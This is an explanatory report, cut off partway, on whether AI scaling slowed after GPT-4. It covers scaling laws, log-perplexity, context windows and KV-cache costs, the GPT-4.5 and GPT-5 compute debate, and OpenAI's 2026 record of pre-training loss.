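# Limits to scaling AI models since 2023, and what follows if long context windows fall short of their advertised length

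## What it means to scale a model, and what a context window is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time by predicting which piece is likely to come next. Scaling such a model means building a bigger version and training it on more text with more computation. Developers did this steadily up to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. For almost three years afterwards, OpenAI's new models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, were hardly better than GPT-4 at predicting text, and many observers concluded that scaling had stopped producing gains. Figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, show steep improvement again. Over the same years, developers released models that accept increasingly long inputs, up to a million tokens and more, although accuracy tends to fall well before an input reaches that length. Whether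 the slowdown was real is a separate question from how much of a million-token input a model can use.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It is often a word, and sometimes part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of web text with 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At that rate, a million tokens is about 700,000 words, or roughly eight novels of ordinary length.

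The parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for it that others still use. To process one token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To learn from the token, it then has to work backwards and compute how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much as the first pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

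training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A developer can use a given amount of compute to train a larger model or to train a smaller one on more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla with the same compute that had gone into Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. Kaplan and colleagues had favored larger models, recommending that a developer with ten times the compute use 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to method, since the earlier experiments used mostly much smaller models and one fixed training schedule. Their own fits suggested that parameters and text should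 grow in equal proportion, about threefold each for ten times the compute.

"A bigger model" is therefore an imprecise phrase, and it has become less precise. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network, of which only 8 billion are used for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. Training compute is a safer measure of scale.

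In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the network goes through a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token. The result is the base model. Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pre-training gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model, which supplies tools and files) lets the model apply it. OpenAI similarly describes post-training as a set of techniques for drawing out abilities that the base model already has, but acknowledges that newer methods can blur the line between the stages.

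Inference compute is the computation needed each time the trained model is used. It grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens, and it recurs with every use, whereas pre-training happens once. Hoffmann's rule works out at about 20 tokens of text per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train some small models on far more than that. This looks wasteful if only training compute is counted, but a small model takes less compute to run. Reasoning increases inference compute, because a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps are also tokens. In one sample from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a request of 75 tokens led to 1,186 tokens of output, of which 1,024 were reasoning that the user never sees.

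### How to score a base model

The score for pre-training is log-perplexity, which research papers call cross-entropy loss, or just loss. Testers take text that the model did not train on, go through it token by token, and note the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With T predictions and probabilities p₁ to p_T:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

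Lower is better, and a model that put probability 1 on every correct token would score 0.

Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Count each word as one token. The first word has nothing before it, so there are three predictions to score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.02 after "I", "like" 0.30 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.05 after "I really like". The negative logarithms are 3.91, 1.20 and 3.00, and their average, the model's score, is 2.70. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.10 and the other words the same probabilities would score 2.47. Raising e to the power of the score gives the perplexity, which is about 15 for the first model. This means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick among 15 equally likely tokens.

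Strong models tested on predictable text do far better. On OpenAI's own code, the GPT-3.5 base model scored about 0.99, and the company's later base models have gone below 0.8. A score of 0.69 would mean that the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, on a geometric average.

Log-perplexity depends on the test text and how it is split into tokens, so changing either changes the score even if the model is no better or worse. It also measures only the base model. OpenAI notes that reasoning before answering drastically improves what a model can do but doesn't change its log-perplexity.

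### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how log-perplexity falls as compute, text and parameters grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that it fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, over eight orders of magnitude. Their formula had no lower limit. As *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts, later studies added a constant because the curves then fitted better. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, worked with this form, which for compute C is:

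L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much a model is trained because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can know for certain which word a stranger will write after "I really like". The other term is the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues split it into two parts, one from having too few parameters and one from having too little training text. One of their three methods balanced these parts to find the best way to divide a training budget between parameters and text.

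Take α = 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), which is 0.891, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold cuts what remains by 11% again. Starting from a reducible loss of 1:

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Gain from the last tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.000 | |
| 10× | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100× | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 1,000× | 0.708 | 0.086 |
| 10,000× | 0.631 | 0.077 |

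Each doubling of compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute gain shrinks every time. Halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. A curve that flattens as compute grows is therefore no evidence that the law has failed. The test is to subtract the irreducible loss and plot the rest on logarithmic axes, where a power law gives a nearly straight line. New models might land above that line, which would be evidence of failure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical fit whose slope can differ between regimes, not as a universal theorem.

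The 11% figure is an illustration, and it is slightly unfair because its exponent of 0.05 comes from the version without a floor. Henighan and colleagues fitted floors for images and got exponents between 0.1 and 0.19. At 0.19, ten times as much compute removes about 35% of the reducible loss. They could not estimate a floor for text, even with results from the largest language models of the day, and OpenAI still lists it as unknown in 2026. So nobody knows how much of a language model's current log-perplexity can still be removed.

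A small fall in log-perplexity does not have to mean a small gain in usefulness. Henighan and colleagues took image models whose loss had nearly levelled off, trained them further to classify images, and found that the larger models kept getting better at it. OpenAI expects the same for text, saying that when log-perplexity is close to its floor, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, but it gives no measurements to support this.

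### What "slowdown" can mean

People who say that scaling has slowed may have any of these in mind:

- Training compute is growing more slowly than it used to. This depends on money, chips and what developers choose to build, and the evidence for it is a count of FLOP.
- Each tenfold of compute buys less. Since absolute gains shrink anyway, the fair comparison is with the gain that the scaling law predicts for that step.
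- What models can do is improving more slowly, by the evidence of tests and of real work.

Any one of them can happen without the others. A laboratory could multiply its compute by ten, get exactly the fall in log-perplexity that the law predicts, and still disappoint its customers. Or it could leave the base model alone for years while post-training makes each release more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 in much this way in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A chart of log-perplexity by release date is easy to misread, because a flat stretch may mean either that extra compute stopped helping or that nobody used any. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart but wished for a second one with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The following sections keep the three meanings apart.

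### The context window

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. OpenAI's developer guide *conversation state* defines it as the maximum for a single request, including input, output and reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the model's training data. Standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents, images, descriptions of the tools the model can call, the results those tools return, and the answer itself all count toward it. Anthropic states a window of one million tokens for its recent models and 200,000 for the rest.

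People can overlook that the input and the answer share one context window. Raschka's guide to context length describes a model with a window of 8,192 tokens and an application that needs 1,500 for the answer, which leaves 6,692 for everything else. Each new request starts with an empty window unless the software sends the earlier text again.

Long windows are expensive because of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built a network on attention alone and called it the Transformer, and today's language models descend from it. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of each token before it, and with its own, which yields one score per pair. It then scales the scores, converts them into weights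 that add up to one, and sums the values in proportion to the weights:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. In "I really like", the network compares the query of "like" with the keys of "I", "really" and "like". The token with the highest score contributes most to the output. The network can't use later tokens, because it would then see the words it is supposed to predict. It does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and repeats the process in each layer. It then computes its probabilities for the next word from the final result.

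A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs of tokens, and a text of a million tokens has about 500 billion. Every head of every layer that uses full attention has to process all of them. Doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs but only doubles the rest of the network's work, so the total computation rises by a factor of less than four. The attention weights also always add up to one, so each additional token takes a share of them, however small. Experiments are needed to determine whether this contributes to the loss of accuracy on long inputs.

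Memory is the other cost. A model that writes an answer would have to recompute the keys and values of the whole text for each new token, so the software stores them. This store is the KV cache (for keys and values), and Raschka gives its size as:

2 × requests served at once × layers × tokens × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A hypothetical but plausible model with 60 layers, 8 heads that store keys and values, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs a cache of about 25 gigabytes for one text of 100,000 tokens and about 246 gigabytes for one of a million. All users can share a single copy of the parameters, but each needs a separate cache, so long inputs reduce the number of people a machine can serve at once. Long inputs also slow the model down, because it has to read the whole cache to generate each new token.

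Developers have partly worked around this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) identifies attention as the main computational bottleneck at extreme lengths. The design it describes merges the stored keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, attends to only some of the merged entries, and keeps the most recent tokens in full. DeepSeek's engineers say this makes a million-token context practical, and their later V4.1-Flash also stores the main cache in 4-bit numbers. The drawback is that most of the distant text reaches the model only in part and in compressed form.

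### Advertised and effective length

The advertised length is the context window the developer states. It means the system will accept an input of that size. Raschka points out that a developer can make a model accept longer inputs by changing a setting or rescaling how the network encodes position, but that the model may still do poorly on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Anthropic tells its customers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

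The effective context length is the longest input at which a model still performs a given task to a stated standard. Finding one planted sentence in a long file is much easier than combining evidence from distant chapters or obeying an instruction from the first page after several hundred more. Tasks are also harder when the file is full of distractors, which are passages that resemble the answer but are wrong. A model with one advertised length therefore has many effective lengths, depending on the task and the standard. A buyer can learn very little from a figure for effective length that omits either.

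### Why the two questions belong together

A developer that cannot or does not want to build a larger base model can get more out of its existing one in other ways. It can give the model long inputs, such as the relevant contract or codebase, so that the model need not rely on what it retained from training. It can let the model reason longer before it answers. Or it can run the model as an agent, which works through a long task in many steps, using tools and adding to its context at each step.

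All of these use up the window. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer. Anthropic's recent models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the window by default. Agents use even more tokens. If each step, with its command and result, adds 5,000 tokens, 200 steps fill a million-token window. Because the model receives the whole history again at every step, it processes about 100 million input tokens in total, most of them repeats.

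Two common remedies are retrieval and compaction. Retrieval means searching a collection first and giving the model only the passages found. Compaction means replacing the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that it can continue. Raschka warns that either can discard a detail that turns out to matter.

If larger base models stop bringing gains, progress would have to come from longer inputs, longer reasoning and longer tasks, all of which depend on the context window working at roughly its advertised length. If the window worked at only a tenth of that length, these substitutes for scale would be limited just when developers most needed them. Renewed gains from pre-training would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a better base model with the same window would still run out of room on a long enough task.

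## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: a larger model that disappointed and a smaller one that replaced it

During the flat stretch after GPT-4, OpenAI built one much larger model, GPT-4.5, which took about ten times GPT-4's training compute by outside estimates. OpenAI offered it to developers for four and a half months, then withdrew it in favor of a cheaper model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. The episode shows a narrower slowdown than many people inferred when they concluded that scaling had stopped working.

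### The reports about Orion

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next flagship model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Its sources were OpenAI employees who had used or tested the model. According to a passage quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reports that the sources saw gains in language but no consistent gain in programming.

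*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, collected that month's press reports. Staff said that Orion already performed about as well as GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but that the finished model was not as far ahead as they had hoped. The scaling law predicts some slowing of this kind, but employees also blamed the training text. OpenAI had used synthetic data, meaning text written by models, and found that it made Orion too much like its predecessors. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) mentions a new "foundations team" whose job was to keep models improving as fresh training data ran short.

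Unnamed employees at Google and Anthropic gave similar accounts of the next Gemini and of Claude 3.5 Opus, whose release had been delayed. The heads of the companies disputed these accounts. "There is no wall," Altman wrote. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he saw no evidence of leveling off, but added that it could happen at any time. The chief executives had an interest in reassuring investors, and neither side gave figures that outsiders could check.

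### GPT-4.5 on sale

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. Two former employees told Kahn (2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*) that the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5. It did not show the across-the-board improvement that name would have promised, and Kahn infers that OpenAI chose the smaller number for that reason. Altman warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, then deleted the line within hours. Developers paid 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, called the model "a nothing burger".

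The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) look better than the model's reception suggests. The table gives the percentages for three models, including o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
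| MMMLU (questions in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark listed. It scored far higher than o3-mini on factual knowledge and far lower on mathematics. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57 to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of question. That is a clear preference, but not an overwhelming one given the price.

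When OpenAI (2025) launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it gave developers three months' notice that GPT-4.5 would leave the API, the interface through which outside software uses its models. It said GPT-4.1 was similar or better on many key capabilities, at much lower cost and with less delay. OpenAI had already expressed doubts in GPT-4.5's release post about serving such a large model for long. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI kept GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, where it stayed for another year. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Announces GPT-5.5 System Updates and Plans to Retire Older AI Models* (2026) dates GPT-4.5's planned removal from ChatGPT to June 2026, together with that of o3, a reasoning model not generally considered a failure.

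GPT-4.5 was expensive compared with GPT-4o in part because OpenAI had been shrinking its everyday models, which critics tended to overlook. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, estimates that GPT-4o and its contemporaries are a quarter to an eighth of GPT-4's size. By Hoffmann's rule, ten times the compute calls for about three times the parameters, which would make GPT-4.5 roughly 12 to 24 times as large as GPT-4o. That is close to the gap in price, but the match is partly circular because the size estimates themselves draw on prices and speeds. Estimates of GPT-4.5's absolute size vary even more, from 4 or 5 trillion parameters in Kahn's report to 10 or 15 trillion in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet*. Despite this uncertainty, a buyer in 2025 was comparing a model larger than GPT-4 with one much smaller than GPT-4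 that had two more years of refinement.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute

Before GPT-5 came out, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* reported another leak that again described a much smaller step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This time, the smaller step did not follow a large increase in compute. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke the pattern and very likely used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch is a research organization that estimates the compute behind AI models, and all the figures below are its estimates, not OpenAI's.

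Until about September 2024, most language models had about 100 times as much pre-training compute as post-training compute. For GPT-4.5, Epoch uses round figures of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. Then researchers found the techniques behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. On Epoch's figures, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for pre-training, so a developer who can choose between the two will spend on post-training first.

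Epoch estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and still reach the same performance:

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Smaller model with reasoning training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

These numbers illustrate a ratio and are not records of actual spending. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate, based on limited data, that changes with the benchmark. The $200 million figure is also rough, since according to a note to the same article, GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less than xAI's Grok 4 (around $500 million).

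OpenAI could have applied the new training to GPT-4.5 itself, but reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt tasks many times, and each attempt is slower and more expensive with a large model. So are the many trial runs that a laboratory needs before it trusts a new method. OpenAI could also have kept the smaller model and added post-training until the total matched GPT-4.5. By the table's figures, that would have meant raising post-training from $2 million to about $180 million, and Epoch thinks OpenAI had neither enough good training tasks nor the time for the experiments. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. Epoch gives less weight to the possibility that OpenAI wanted a model that was cheaper to run, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, which means teaching a small model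 to imitate it.

OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have continued the old trend, would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments, so he thought tying up around half of them "would be pretty irresponsible". He expected no run of that size before 2027.

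GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. It bases this on OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch expected this shift to be temporary. One estimate it cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training compute becomes $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight, so post-training would soon stop being cheap. Epoch therefore expected the shift to last not much more than a year and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though shortages of good text or reinforcement-learning tasks might prevent this. It also noted that training compute is getting harder to define. If a large model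 writes the training data for a smaller one, the compute used to train the large model arguably counts toward the smaller one's total.

Whether the forecast came true is unclear. GPT-6 arrived in September 2026, and OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its pre-training that year mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but gives no FLOP count. Anthropic's figures do not suggest that a larger run was necessary. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's record of pre-training loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, adds a statement from his 2020 co-author Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier,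 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. Outside estimates for GPT-4.5 are around 2.5 to 3 × 10²⁶. Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed more than bigger runs.

### Does it follow that scaling has stopped working?

In 2025, many people inferred from GPT-4.5's disappointing performance that scaling had stopped working. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum essay, takes the disappointment for granted and works out what should follow. It cites the fact that GPT-4.5 used nearly ten times GPT-4's compute, underwhelmed people and was being phased out of the API within months, and that xAI's Grok 3 also disappointed after a large increase in compute. It argues that people who expected rapid progress because every earlier scale-up had beaten expectations should expect less when one falls short. This reasoning is fair, but it holds only if GPT-4.5 improved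 less than its extra compute should have made it improve.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a separate laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, gave the view its best-known slogan in late 2024. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and the field was now back in "the age of wonder and discovery". People took this as an insider's admission, but he went on to say that "scaling the right thing matters now more than ever", which is advice about what to scale. He offered no measurements. He also stood to benefit if he was right, because a young laboratory has better prospects if success no longer depends on spending the most money.

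The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, has a more careful version. He does not say that the scaling law has failed, and would not be surprised if its curve had no kink at all. He makes two other claims:

- The pre-training compute of leading models used to grow more than tenfold a year and now grows less than threefold.
- Each tenfold increase brings less practical benefit than it used to, possibly because developers have already trained on all the books and have mostly things like Reddit comments left to add.

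He guesses that pre-training now gives AI progress about half the push it gave before GPT-4, and leaves open whether the slump is permanent.

Ord's claim about growth is well supported, and he could have put it more strongly. He cites Epoch's estimate that OpenAI's leading model, almost three years after GPT-4, had taken only about twice GPT-4's compute, which is growth of around 1.3 times a year. In Epoch's broader count, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its compute. Over the same period, the largest training runs, regardless of model quality, grew fivefold a year, or about 56 times in total.

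The claim about value rests mainly on two laboratories' experience. OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5, and xAI had scaled the most but had only about the fifth-best model in Ord's ranking. The magazine Transformer offers another explanation for xAI's Grok 4, that the company had spent heavily without matching its rivals' algorithms. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told the magazine that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". If so, Grok 4 is evidence about xAI's methods at least as much as about scale. The Claude models of 2026 do fit Ord's view in one respect, because he is describing gains from adding GPUs and excludes gains from better methods at the same scale.

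tmychow tried to measure whether GPT-4.5 fell short. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because they came out within eight months of each other, their methods should be similar and compute should account for most of the difference between them. tmychow fitted benchmark scores against pre-training compute for the eight and extended the line to GPT-4.5. This requires an estimate of GPT-4's compute, which the rule of six operations per parameter per token supplies. According to leaks, GPT-4 used 280 billion parameters per token and trained on 13 trillion tokens:

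6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A second estimate, based on the reported number of chips and weeks, is about 2 × 10²⁵. tmychow uses 2.5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and ten times that for GPT-4.5, and finds that GPT-4.5 falls on or above the line.

This is decent evidence against the idea that GPT-4.5 was a failure of scaling, but the line comes from another company's models, and benchmark scores also reflect post-training. A reader noted under the essay that post-training has become more effective, and perhaps more focused on benchmarks, so nobody can separate its effects from those of scale without the base models. Better post-training in 2025 might explain some of GPT-4.5's position on the line.

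GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, but it competed with models that had it. Kaplan's post scores OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch builds from many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives the scores as 127 for GPT-4o, 137 for GPT-4.5, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3, although GPT-4.5 has a lower pre-training loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902). GPT-4.5 gained ten points over GPT-4o without reasoning, but scored below models that gained more from reasoning on weaker bases. OpenAI wrote at launch that pre-training and reasoning would complement each other. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 therefore mixes two different uses of compute, and we can learn little from it about the returns to either one alone.

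GPT-4.5's compute advantage over some competitors was also smaller than "ten times GPT-4" suggests. A commenter under *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on a cluster about 14 times as fast as GPT-4's, and some competitors on clusters about four times as fast, so the gap between them is only about threefold. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05 from the scaling law, three times the compute removes about 5% of the reducible loss, which few users would notice. The commenter expects clusters to be 120 to 250 times faster than GPT-4.5's by 2028 to 2030, and is not convinced that a threefold increase can show the effect of one that large.

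### Which slowdown this was

Training compute grew more slowly, at least in the final runs of the models that people used. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, if Epoch is right, and most of the best models from other developers were not much larger than GPT-4. Limited money and chips explain much of the slowdown, even if the scaling law still holds.

GPT-4.5 sits below GPT-4 on OpenAI's loss chart, so the tenfold increase in compute appears to have lowered the loss. Without knowing the irreducible loss, nobody can say whether the loss fell as much as the scaling law predicts. Ord's claim about practical value is separate and could still be true, since OpenAI seems to have judged that GPT-4.5 was worth less to customers than it cost to run.

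Progress in what models could do did not slow down much either. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. According to Epoch AI, this length grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, over about 33 months, and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, over about 29 months. It therefore doubled roughly every six months in both periods. This is a single measure, and Epoch warns that comparing generations is difficult because tests that challenged GPT-3 are too easy for GPT-5. Still, the growth is hard to reconcile with the impression that GPT-5 was a minor upgrade. The step to GPT-5 looked small because OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4.

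## OpenAI's record of pre-training loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward, a measure laboratories normally keep secret. Before that, outsiders had to judge GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 from leaks, prices and benchmark scores, none of which isolates pre-training. The series is nearly flat from GPT-4 to late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, and then falls steeply in 2026. This is good evidence that OpenAI's pre-training is improving quickly again, but much weaker evidence that larger training runs are the reason.

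### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki calls a base model a compressor, because predicting text and compressing it are equivalent tasks. A compression program that uses the model's predictions needs −log₂ p bits to store a token to which the model assigned probability p, so likely tokens take less space than unlikely ones. Dividing a model's log-perplexity by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives the average number of bits per token. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 could store a million tokens of code in about 179 kilobytes, and a model with 0.76 could do it in about 137.

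According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. Pachocki says he chose code because OpenAI now relies most on the loss on code when it judges its pre-training. He adds that code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. He acknowledges that the figures help competitors, but thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more, and he wants developers to agree on limits tied to the loss.

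### The values

The table lists the values Pachocki states and the two 机器之心 gives for o3 and GPT-4.5, which fit the same series. The third column is e^(−log-perplexity), the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI links with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
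| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | |
| Unnamed recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Not yet known |

GPT-4's typical probability of 40% is a geometric average over tokens of very unequal difficulty, not the share of tokens it guesses correctly. In code, a closing bracket is often almost certain, while the name of a new function could be nearly anything. Suppose that 60% of the tokens are certain and all of the log-perplexity comes from the other 40%. Lowering the log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.76 then raises the typical probability on the hard tokens by about half, from about 10% to about 15%, while the overall average rises only from 40% to 47%.

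Small differences in loss per token add up over a passage. The gap between 0.91 and 0.76 is 0.15 per token, or 15 over 100 tokens, so the later model assigns a typical 100-token passage about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times the probability that GPT-4 does.

The abilities in the last column were linked to scores after the fact. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that particular abilities would appear at particular scores, and he does not know what models will be able to do in the range from 0.68 to 0.70. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on this axis. The score may rank OpenAI's base models well, but so far it has not let anyone predict what the next one can do.

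### Three flat years, then a steep fall

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5's pre-training loss by about 0.08. By thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-5.2's base model had about the same loss as GPT-4's, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 did better, but later models up to GPT-5.2 lost that gain. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large, and an unreleased internal OpenAI model does better still.

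The model that began solving open problems has a pre-training loss about 0.15 below GPT-4's, a drop almost twice as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Some of that drop only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI spent early 2026 getting its base models back to that level, and only the models after GPT-5.5 improved on it.

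Raschka sees the chart as confirmation of what he had been saying since 2025, that pre-training was "not plateauing, but it's boring". In his account, reinforcement learning and agent software got most of the attention while pre-training remained the foundation for both. This only partly fits OpenAI's series, because its released base models did plateau on this test between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the company may have been learning from research it had not yet used. His view holds up better for 2026, and he expects the large laboratories to keep investing in pre-training.

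OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 to long-term research, investment in compute and, to a smaller extent, automation, meaning AI systems doing some of the research. It says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki thinks automation's part could grow quickly. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model at about 0.76 started to solve one after another. He thinks a similar run of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027, though he notes that machine learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. This is an argument by analogy from one field, and the difference he notes is serious, because experiments need chips and time however good the ideas are.

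### Whether the shape is an artifact

Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, according to thezvi, who doubts it but considers it possible. The test itself could bend the curve in several ways, with different effects.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may make the losses on the chart hard to compare. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o moved to o200k. thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens to choose from, so it tends to split a text into fewer, longer pieces, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one. A model with an average loss of 0.91 per old token has a total loss of 910. An equally good model with the new tokenizer has the same total loss over 950 tokens,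 or about 0.96 per token, which looks worse.

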